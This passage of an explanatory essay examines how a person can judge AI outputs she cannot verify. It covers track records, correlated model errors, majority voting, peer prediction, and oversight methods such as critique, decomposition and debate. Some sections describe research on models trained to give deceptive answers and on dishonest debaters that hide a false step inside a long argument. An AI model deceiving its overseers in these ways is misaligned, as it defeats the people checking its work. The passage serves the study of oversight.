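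Lloyd can't use complementarity to check whether tonight's answer is right. Calculating complementarity requires the correct answers, so it describes only past cases in which somebody found out the truth.

### Does a track record carry over to cases nobody can check?

Every track record is based on outputs that people could check. Durán and Formanek assume that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. But outputs that people can check may differ from the rest in ways that matter. A question with a known answer is often one that people have written about, so the answer may have been in the model's training data. Such a question also tends to be short and definite, like one about the year of a trial, unlike the question of what home visits would save in this region.

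Suppose the manager collects 1,000 claims from the system's past summaries. She can check 800 of them and finds that 784 (98%) are right. The other 200 are forecasts and judgements that she can't check. The table shows four possibilities.

| Right among the 200 unchecked claims | Right among all 1,000 | Accuracy she observes |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 980 | 98% |
| 80% | 944 | 98% |
| 50% | 884 | 98% |
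| 20% | 824 | 98% |

She observes the same 98% in every row, so she can't tell from her record which row she is in. Without further assumptions, she knows only that between 784 and 984 of the 1,000 claims are right.

Checking more claims of the same kind would make her estimate of 98% more precise, but she would still know nothing about how accurate the forecasts are. The estimate is accurate to within about one percentage point with 800 checked claims, and would be accurate to within about a tenth of a point with 80,000. That added precision doesn't help if her decision depends on a forecast.

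Schmidt and Blatt's rescue robot shows how relying on a tool's past success could cause harm. The robot maps radiation levels, but its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects. In a contaminated laboratory, the radiation may come from something that isn't solid. A police officer who had used the map successfully 50 times around solid objects would have no evidence that it worked in that laboratory.

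The record still has some value. If a system gets a fifth of the trial dates wrong, the manager has good reason to doubt its forecasts as well. But a good record on easy questions doesn't establish that the system is reliable on harder ones.

### Ways to extend the record

Goldman's eclipse example suggests one reply, which is that the manager can wait until the outcome of each forecast is known and then add the result to the record. Correct forecasts are stronger evidence if they are specific. Someone who guesses has a one in 32 chance of getting five yes-or-no forecasts right, but only about a one in three million chance if each forecast has 20 equally likely answers.

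Waiting for results is slow, though, and after two years the supplier will probably have replaced the model. Even if the manager records 20 forecasts and all of them come true, the system's accuracy on such forecasts could still be as low as about 86%, at the usual 95% confidence level. She can save time by asking the current model to forecast past admissions from still older data, provided that the region never published the results and the model can't have learned them. But neither method helps if the region funds home visits everywhere, because nobody could then check the savings forecast.

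She can also pay for checks that are normally too expensive. Suppose a specialist could check 150 of her 200 unchecked claims for €500 each. She picks 30 of them at random, spends €15,000 and learns that 24 are right. Her best estimate is then that 80% of the 150 are right, although the true figure could plausibly be from about 61% to 92%. If it is 80%, between 904 and 954 of all 1,000 claims are right, a much narrower range than before.

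The sample has to be random. If she chose the 30 claims that looked easiest to check, she would have the original problem again. Even a random sample of the 150 gives no information about the last 50, which no specialist can check.

For some of those 50 claims, she may be able to check a consequence. If home visits prevent admissions, emergency calls from the patients who receive them should probably fall too, and the ambulance service can count the calls. She can also find some errors by logic alone, such as a forecast of savings whose parts don't add up to the total.

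A successful prediction may be only weak evidence for a claim, even when a failed one would be strong evidence against it. Suppose the manager thinks the claim is 50% likely, and that calls would certainly fall if it were true. If there was an 80% chance of calls falling even if the claim were false, because of a mild winter for instance, a fall raises her estimate only to about 56%. If that chance was 10%, a fall raises it to about 91%. This is why Goldman asks whether a treated system recovers faster than untreated ones do. Some claims have no consequence that anyone could observe before the decision, so the manager can judge them only by the system's record on other questions.

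### A machine cannot vouch for a claim

Another objection is that an AI system can say the forecast is sound but can't take responsibility for saying so, even if its record is excellent. A colleague who tells the manager the same thing is vouching for the forecast. She can ask him how he knows, and he will have to answer for it if he was careless. Schmidt and Blatt make a related point when they tie justification to human agents, who can give reasons for their beliefs and answer for them.

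In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen argues that relying on what one cannot check is an unsolved problem for science. Philosophers commonly explain scientific knowledge through networks of trust between researchers, but opaque AI applications do not fit easily into these networks. According to Koskinen, existing accounts of scientific instruments address either opacity or the question of who the agent is, but not both.

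The usual reply is that people also rely on measuring instruments, which can't guarantee their own readings. A nurse relies on a thermometer because somebody tested it against a known standard. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* similarly argues that the reliability of medical AI gives doctors a reason to trust its results without more transparency.

The reply is right that reliance does not require a speaker. But a thermometer measures one quantity, within a range its maker has tested, while a language model will answer almost any question. The comparison works best for AI systems with a similarly narrow use. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic laboratory that uses an automatic tool to compare voices, but only when the length, language and quality of the recordings fall within tested limits. A savings forecast has no tested limits, so the manager still has to ask whether the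 system's record applies to this forecast.

A nurse who relies on a thermometer has someone to complain to if it is wrong, because the maker guarantees it and the hospital has it tested. A person can take responsibility for an AI output in a similar way, but should be clear about what the signature covers. Bird and Hills (2024) argue in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge* that the division of labour in science makes it inevitable that experts will assert things they know only at second hand. A statistician who signs an AI system's forecast may therefore be doing something quite normal if he relies on colleagues who examined the data. If he relies only on the AI system, his signature gives a manager who uses the forecast someone to hold responsible, but no new evidence that the forecast is right.

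### Believing an output and acting on it

The manager can use the forecast without believing it. If she believed it, she would tell others that home visits save money and rely on it in her other plans. Instead, she can act on it provisionally, for one purpose, while noting that nobody has verified it and deciding what result would make her stop. Ferrario and colleagues describe reliability similarly, as a reason to use outputs in action and further deliberation, though later evidence can overturn that reason.

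Suppose that funding the visits across the region would gain €3 million if the forecast is right and lose €2 million if it is wrong. Funding them is then worthwhile on average if the forecast has more than a 40% chance of being right. At 50%, the average gain is €0.5 million, so the manager could reasonably fund the visits while thinking the forecast is as likely to be false as true.

She could do better by running a trial in one district first. If the trial cost €200,000 and reliably showed whether the forecast was right, the region would fund the full scheme only if it was. The average gain would be €1.5 million (half of €3 million) minus the €200,000 for the trial, or €1.3 million. A real trial would be less conclusive and would take time, but it could still be worth running even if the gain were much smaller.

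Under the break-even rule, higher stakes justify more checking. Schmidt and Blatt use a familiar philosophical example to ask whether the stakes also affect what a person knows. A man wants to make a deposit on a Friday but sees a long queue at his bank. He remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays, so he plans to come back the next day. In one case, missing the deposit would mean a small fine, and in the other it would be disastrous. Some philosophers conclude that he knows the bank will be open in the first case but not in the second. Others conclude that the stakes change only what it is sensible for him to do.

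The region can stop the home visits if they don't work. If it also closed a hospital ward because it expected fewer admissions, it could not easily reopen the ward and rehire the staff. The manager would need much better evidence for closing the ward than for starting the visits, even though both decisions depend on the same forecast.

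## Can agreement between answers stand in for a check?

The manager can't check the savings forecast herself, but she can compare it with other answers. She could ask the same AI system ten more times, try systems from two other companies, or ask people who haven't seen any of the AI answers. Goldman's point that a copied opinion adds no evidence applies to all three, and a short calculation shows how much copying matters.

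### Three sources that agree

Suppose three sources answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time. They therefore agree in 52% of cases, and a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose that half the time all three sources copy a single answer, which is right 80% of the time. They are then unanimous and right in 65.6% of cases, and unanimous and wrong in 10.4%. They agree more often than before, in 76% of cases, but a unanimous answer is now right only about 86% of the time.

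Mistakes that several sources make on the same items are correlated errors. The correlation ρ is 0 if the sources err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the copying example it is 0.5. Researchers often convert it into an effective number of independent sources:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three sources with ρ = 0.5 count as 1.5 independent ones by this formula. It measures how much independent information the votes contain but does not predict how often the majority will be right.

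### Asking the same model again

Language models draw their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Self-consistency means sampling many answers from one model and keeping the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites a well-known early result in which a vote over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%.

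Voting can work even if most of the samples are wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different answers, none of them above 5%, the right answer almost always wins a vote of 40. But if the model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer wins about 22% of votes with 40 samples and about 1% with 400. Asking once would be better, since that gives the right answer 30% of the time. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that the vote converges on the model's most likely answer, whether or not it is right.

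*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting among answers lowered the accuracy of small models on most of the hard science problems tested. Neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about its words showed which problems were suitable for voting.

Agreement may be an even weaker check when models reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off, using 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Giving more weight to confident answers did not significantly beat a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

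Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, studied documents that give familiar words a special meaning. Without the definition, models often repeated the same wrong answer, and neither the repetition nor their stated confidence reliably showed that the answer was wrong. For example, if the region's contracts count only stays of more than 24 hours as admissions, a model that has not seen this definition could give the same wrong figure ten times. Supplying the definition corrected most errors on artificial questions but only about half of those on real contracts.

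The gain from polling in mathematics may not carry over to questions without a convenient check. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that polling did not consistently improve accuracy across five benchmarks, even when it used 25 times as much compute as a single answer.

### Asking different models

Four papers tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes. Three used models as judges: *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), *SynthAVE* (2026) and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026). The fourth, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), used 568 forecasting questions. The last figure in the table comes from applying the formula above to that paper's correlation.

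| Source | Models and task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families, judging how two sentences relate | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 judge set-ups, labelling products | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 judges built from 5 small open-weight models, choosing the better of two responses | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, same task | 0.56 | 1.4 |
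| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, making forecasts | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Kohli's nine models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if errors were independent. The majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8%. Nine equally accurate models with independent errors would have reached about 94%, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of such gaps.

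Still, when all nine models gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority answer when at least one model gave a different one. The manager can therefore start by checking the answers the models disagree on, as long as she doesn't count the unanimous ones as already checked.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models matched more often if they shared a developer or underlying design, or were similar in size. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies.

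The evidence is mixed on whether models from the same developer make more strongly correlated errors. SynthAVE's judges had an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel the difference was small, and the three most similar pairs all came from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlation within families on one dataset but not on another. Shared training data is a plausible cause of the correlation, but none of these comparisons isolates its effect.

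The three recent models that Hossain and colleagues tested were each 91% to 93% accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Their errors had little in common with those of the small open-weight models. However, a panel with more independent votes can still be less accurate if the added models are weak. Combining six leading models with five small ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the combined majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three recent models together.

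Some shared errors come from a shared convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question that four models all answered with 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The answer key gave the same quantity as 11.44 kilojoules per gram. A fifth model using the same convention would have agreed with the other four, but a person who reread the question might have noticed the unit.

Panels can still be useful. SynthAVE's panel outperformed each of its judges. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites work by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. That comparison covered only 31 questions, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

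A second model can also be useful without giving its own answer. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett (2026) has the second model read the first model's answer and measures the probability it assigns to the words. A low probability can flag an answer that the first model gave with complete confidence. But if both models have learned the same misconception, the second may assign a high probability to the wrong answer.

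### Asking people

People's errors are correlated too, but the available figures suggest the correlation is weaker than between models. The Oracle's Fingerprint cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, compared with 0.77 between its models. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison is rough, because he drew the panels from pooled responses and used the majority of 100 people as the right answer.

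One independent person's answer can greatly change how likely a shared answer is to be right. In the copying example, the three sources' unanimous answer was right about 86% of the time. That figure rises to about 96% if a colleague who is also right 80% of the time independently reaches the same answer, and falls to about 61% if she reaches the opposite one.

The colleague has to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and without asking the same system. If the manager emails the forecast to three colleagues and asks whether it looks right, automation bias may lead them all to accept it. The manager will learn more by sending them the admission figures and asking each for an estimate. They may still share an error if they all trained in the same department or read the same report.

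### Peer prediction

Agreement has another weakness when people or systems gain from it. If the manager paid her colleagues for matching answers, each could do well by guessing what the others would say. Peer prediction methods reward honest reports by comparing them with other reports, without needing the true answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced the name in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), and their method scores a report by how well it predicts someone else's.

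Suppose two nurses separately judge whether a pilot of home visits went well. Everyone initially thinks it 50% likely that it did. A nurse gets a good impression 80% of the time if the pilot went well and 20% of the time if it did not. A nurse with a good impression should therefore expect the other to have one with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. One suitable score is

score = ln(probability of the other report, given mine / probability of the other report beforehand)

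If the reports match, each nurse scores ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31. If they differ, each scores ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45. As long as the other nurse is honest, an honest report scores 0.07 on average and a false one scores −0.21.

Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither nurse can gain by changing her strategy alone. But in another equilibrium, both nurses write "good" whatever they saw. Each then scores 0.31 every time, more than honest reporting earns, and the manager learns nothing about the pilot. Some later versions avoid rewarding such empty agreement but need further assumptions.

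### The Bayesian truth serum

To calculate these scores, the manager needs to know the probabilities in advance. Prelec's *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004) avoids this by asking each person two things: their own answer, and what share of the group they expect to give each answer. A person who gives answer k receives

score = ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The value yⱼ is the person's own prediction for answer j, and α is a positive weight. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than people predicted. The second term penalises inaccurate predictions and is zero when the prediction is perfect.

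Suppose ten staff members say whether they would recommend home visits to a relative. Four answer yes and predict 40% yes, while six answer no and predict 20% yes. The geometric mean of the predictions is 26.4% for yes and 71.3% for no. With α = 1, the scores are:

| Answer | Share | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | ln(0.40/0.264) = 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
| No | 60% | ln(0.60/0.713) = −0.17 | −0.10 | −0.28 |

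The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than the group expected. Answering honestly improves a person's expected score because people can treat their own opinion as slight evidence of what others think. Someone who would recommend the visits should therefore expect that view to be more common than the group predicts.

Prelec proves that honest answers are an equilibrium when the group is large enough, so the example with ten people only illustrates the arithmetic. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) sets out the underlying model, which assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. The model also assumes that, given the true distribution, each person's opinion is an independent draw from it.

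An honest answer in this sense is one the person believes. If everyone in the group has read the same mistaken report, they can all answer honestly and be wrong. The score doesn't correct this. Prelec designed it for subjective questions, where there may be no external fact to check the answers against.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use the same two questions to look for the right answer. Their method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular.

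Their best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly answer yes because Philadelphia is large and famous, and they expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg answer no, but they also expect many others to get it wrong. Suppose 60% answer yes and predict 90% yes on average, while 40% answer no and predict 70% yes. The average prediction is then 82% yes and 18% no. The correct answer, "no", is surprisingly popular because 40% chose it when only 18% were predicted to.

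This theorem guarantees that the method selects the right answer, not just an honest one, if it has unlimited respondents who meet the assumptions. But some respondents must have relevant evidence, and people must have a reasonable idea of how others will answer. If everyone believed that Philadelphia was the capital and predicted that everyone else did too, no answer would be surprisingly popular.

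Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) adapted the rule to language models in *Beyond Majority Voting*. They estimated each model's prediction of the others' answers from how often the models' answers coincided across many questions. In their setting, the rule did no better than majority voting on average, which they attribute to models having less of the systematic bias that the rule relies on in human crowds. Their inverse version of the rule outperformed majority voting in their tests, including on maternal-health data. Their main proofs assume that the models' answers are independent once the right answer is fixed, but they also extend the theory to cases without this assumption.

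### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to models that may try to deceive. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of model A's answer before and after seeing model B's answer. Model B scores well if its answer made model A's easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues show that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

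Researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Retraining it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters and nobody supplied the right answers.

Results varied with the expert and the subject. Depending on the pairing of models, the honest version outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions. Larger experts were often less useful. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, correct answers tended to score lower than wrong ones, though the same model did much better when it simply judged the answers. Average scores rose with accuracy in mathematics (a correlation of 0.80), were almost unrelated to it in the humanities (0.02), and fell with it in general knowledge (−0.56).

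The method can also fail when too many participants deceive. In one test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers were rewarded more than honest ones when two or more participants were deceptive. Results were better with a much smaller expert, though they were mixed when three of the four participants deceived.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a different reward, designed to give nothing for empty agreement. Several models judge whether answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the method counts how often both say "correct" (a), only the first does (b), only the second does (c), or neither does (d), and computes ad − bc. If a = 5, d = 3 and b = c = 1, the result is 14. A judge who always says "correct" gets zero, because d and either b or c are then zero, which makes both products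 zero.

With three judges of about 7 billion parameters each, the method reached 70.7% accuracy on general-knowledge and academic questions, compared with 60.0% for the best alternative. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each, it raised accuracy from 18.1% to 22.5%, which is still below the roughly 25% expected from random guessing.

The reward depends on the truth only through the pattern of agreement between judges. To avoid negative payments, the method multiplies the results from two separate batches of tasks. A judge who swaps "correct" and "incorrect" throughout reverses the sign of both results, so the payment stays the same. Two judges who both call long answers correct and short ones incorrect can also earn as much as two perfect judges, if half the answers are long and half are correct.

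Chen and colleagues rule out this second case by assuming that judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. They argue that this holds naturally because the models run separately. But the models in Kohli's panel also answered separately, and all nine were wrong on 51 items. Models that can't copy each other's answers can still repeat a mistake they have all learned.

### Checking whether answers fit together

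The manager can also compare answers to different questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka and Sudhir, 2024) tests whether a model's forecasts obey the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. At those odds, a bet that pays €1 if a party wins would sell for 60 cents. Someone who sold one bet on each party would collect €1.20 and pay out at most €1, because both parties can't win. The size of this guaranteed profit, here at least 20 cents, measures how inconsistent the forecasts are.

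Paleka and Sudhir found that this measure correlates with later Brier scores, which average the squared difference between forecast probabilities and what happened. A developer can therefore get some indication of a forecaster's quality before any outcome is known.

The manager might ask the system for the chance that home visits reduce admissions, and separately for the chance that they both reduce admissions and save money within two years. If the system answers 55% and 65%, at least one figure must be wrong, because two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone. If it answers 65% and 55%, the forecasts are consistent, but both could still be far too high.

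## Can one AI system help a person check another?

The manager can also ask a second AI system to help her judge the first system's summary, rather than to make another forecast. The second system can point out possible faults (critique), split the conclusion into smaller claims (decomposition), or argue with another model in front of her (debate). Researchers study these methods under the name scalable oversight, mainly because they expect AI systems to become too capable for people to grade them reliably during training, but a person who uses AI outputs at work has much the same problem.

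In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple form of scalable oversight, in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering difficult questions. These people did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did unaided.

A second system's opinion of the summary is another AI output, so it doesn't verify anything by itself. It helps the manager only if it leaves her with a question that is easier to answer than the original one.

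### Critique

In critique, a model reads an answer and comments on possible faults, attaching each comment to a passage. The person then decides which comments are correct, so critique helps only if confirming a fault is easier than finding it. If the model comments that a trial had 600 patients in each group, not 6,000, the manager can confirm this in a minute, although she might have read the summary three times without suspecting the number.

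McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe a critic that OpenAI trained to review computer code written by ChatGPT. The training had three main steps:

1. Paid reviewers inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. OpenAI asked them to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts.
2. Models wrote several critiques of the altered code. The reviewers rated these, noting whether each one mentioned the inserted bug and whether it invented others.
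3. The researchers trained one model to predict the ratings and then trained the critic, CriticGPT, to write critiques that this model rated highly.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still found many more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the reviewers' shorter comments and gaps in knowledge, and they think some programmers could outperform the models.

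The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques caught more real problems but contained more false ones, and even CriticGPT's critiques had many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than human ones. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments, and could delete or add to them, wrote much more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than those of unaided reviewers.

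The more false alarms a critic raises, the less time it saves the manager. Suppose a document makes 100 claims, ten of them wrong, and a critic flags eight of the wrong claims and 18 of the right ones. At half an hour per claim, checking the 26 flagged claims takes her 13 hours, compared with 50 hours for all 100, but misses two errors. If she deletes every flagged claim without checking it, she removes eight wrong claims but also loses 18 correct ones.

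McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a reviewer had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a reviewer who could read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. The critic probably helped to locate errors, but the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and a convincing critique may have led some reviewers to mark down a good answer.

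AI critics may be less useful when the fault is a weak argument. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025), professional readers gave lower scores to AI-written critiques of academic articles than to AI-written abstracts. The critiques were consistent with one another but offered little insight.

### Decomposition

Decomposition means splitting a large claim into parts that a person can check separately. The research organisation Ought used the term "factored cognition" for a version of this in 2018. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes it as a person breaking a difficult task into subtasks, each of which they can solve in a manageable time.

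An AI system can propose the parts. For the forecast that home visits would save money within two years, it might list these:

- The region would visit 10,000 patients.
- Without visits, these patients would have 5,000 hospital admissions in two years.
- The visits would prevent a fifth of the admissions, or 1,000.
- Each prevented admission would save €6,000, or €6 million in total.
- The visits would cost €300 a patient over the two years, or €3 million in total.

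The forecast saving is therefore €3 million. The manager can look up past admissions, and the finance department can tell her what an admission costs. She can also work out that the saving would disappear if the visits prevented only a tenth of the admissions, so she should spend most of her time checking the third claim.

Each part must be easier to check than the whole forecast, and the manager must also be able to judge whether the parts together support the conclusion. The five claims omit the fact that a hospital saves the full €6,000 only if it can reduce beds or staff when fewer patients arrive. She could confirm all five and still not notice this. Software has a similar problem, since a complex bug can involve many separate lines of a program. McAleese and colleagues did not test their critics on such bugs.

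Small doubts also add up. If a conclusion depends on ten claims, and each is 98% likely to be right after a check, the chance that all ten are right is only about 82%, assuming the errors are independent.

### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Most experiments since then have used a version like this:

1. The researchers give each of two models one of two possible answers to defend.
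2. Both models write an opening argument at the same time.
3. In each later round, they read the earlier arguments and respond.
4. A judge who knows less than the debaters reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

The opposing model has a reason to point out the flaws in an argument, so the judge doesn't have to find them. For debate to help, deciding which argument survives the objections has to be easier than answering the question directly. The proposal assumes that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. In its original form, the debate also narrows to one small claim that the judge can check, and the result settles the whole dispute.

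In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story. They could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text exactly. The researchers trained 30 people as judges, kept 21 of them after a test phase, and collected 953 judgements in the final phase. They compared debate with having the judge question a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

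| Help available to the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The debate format accounts for ten points of the 28-point gain in human judges' accuracy. A single adviser without a debate raised accuracy by 18 points, even though it was as likely to defend the wrong answer as the right one. It helped because any genuine quotation gave the judge information about a story they could not read.

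Judges could rely on the marked quotations without trusting either debater. Khan and colleagues point out that without the quotations, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and the judge could not detect it. If the manager sets up a debate about home visits, she should therefore require both models to quote from the trial reports, and she should check the quotations herself or with a simple text search.

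Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used language models as judges to compare debate with a single adviser and with no help on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate was better than a single adviser on every task. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not read, debate was also better than no help, though not as good as giving the judge the article. On the other tasks, debate was at most slightly better than no help.

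In practice, an AI system usually chooses which answer to argue for. When Kenton and colleagues let the AI choose its side, judges with a single AI adviser were equally convinced whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Judges who saw a debate were somewhat less likely to accept a right choice but much better at rejecting a wrong one.

### Arguments too long to refute

A dishonest debater can exploit the length of an argument. Suppose one model supports a false conclusion with 100 subclaims, of which 99 are true. Its opponent may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the false subclaim in a reasonable time. The first model may not know where the error is either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

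The paper instead has one model, the prover, split the claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, give each a probability. In the example, an honest estimator could give every subclaim 99%. This implies that about one of the 100 is false, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion, and the estimator doesn't have to identify the false one. If the prover can't tell the false subclaim from the true ones, it can't show which estimate is badly wrong. The proof depends on limits to what the two models can compute, so it doesn't show how well people would judge such a debate.

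A related problem is how much computing power debate requires. The theory of debate originally assumed that an honest debater could simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. In an earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, a polynomial number such as 50² is 2,500 steps, while an exponential number such as 2⁵⁰ is about a million billion.

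### Debates about real-world claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after reading AI arguments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while reading a single AI adviser's arguments lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each other, and each had three turns of up to 100 words.

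Debate significantly raised the share of correct judgements, from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, the share fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Debate probably helped people correct false beliefs, but 57.6% is a modest result when guessing gives 50%. Based on the percentages, about 92 people probably judged the debates, and in a group of that size 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve.

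Combining several people's judgements gave better results. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and took a majority vote, the groups were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%. People who discussed the debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it, so discussion did not help. If the manager wants colleagues to judge a debate, she can save time by having them read it separately and vote.

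In both Carro and colleagues' study and Khan and colleagues' study, judges who felt confident were right more often. Judgements with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time in the first study and 94% of the time in the second, which used hidden stories and marked quotations. A confident verdict is therefore much more useful when the debaters have to give evidence that the judge can check.

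AI judges had mixed results in Carro and colleagues' debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Debate may also become less reliable as the gap between debaters and judge grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes work by Engels and colleagues that compared four forms of oversight in games. At a fixed gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system became stronger.

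### When the wrong side is more persuasive

A judge who can't check the evidence may choose the better-presented answer. Khan and colleagues made their AI advisers more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. With a single adviser, this lowered an AI judge's accuracy because it helped advisers defend wrong answers more than right ones. In debates, accuracy was higher when the advisers were more persuasive.

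An experiment on fact-checking shows how strongly a one-sided argument can mislead people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true, with 20 claims per person. Writers had designed the claims, half of which were true, to fool readers. One group had no help. Each of the others had Wikipedia passages, a ChatGPT explanation, both, or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

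Overall, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. They took about one minute per claim to read and judge the explanation, compared with two and a half minutes for the passages. But the results depended heavily on whether ChatGPT had reached the right answer, which it did for 78% of the claims.

| Help available | People correct when ChatGPT was right | People correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
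|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
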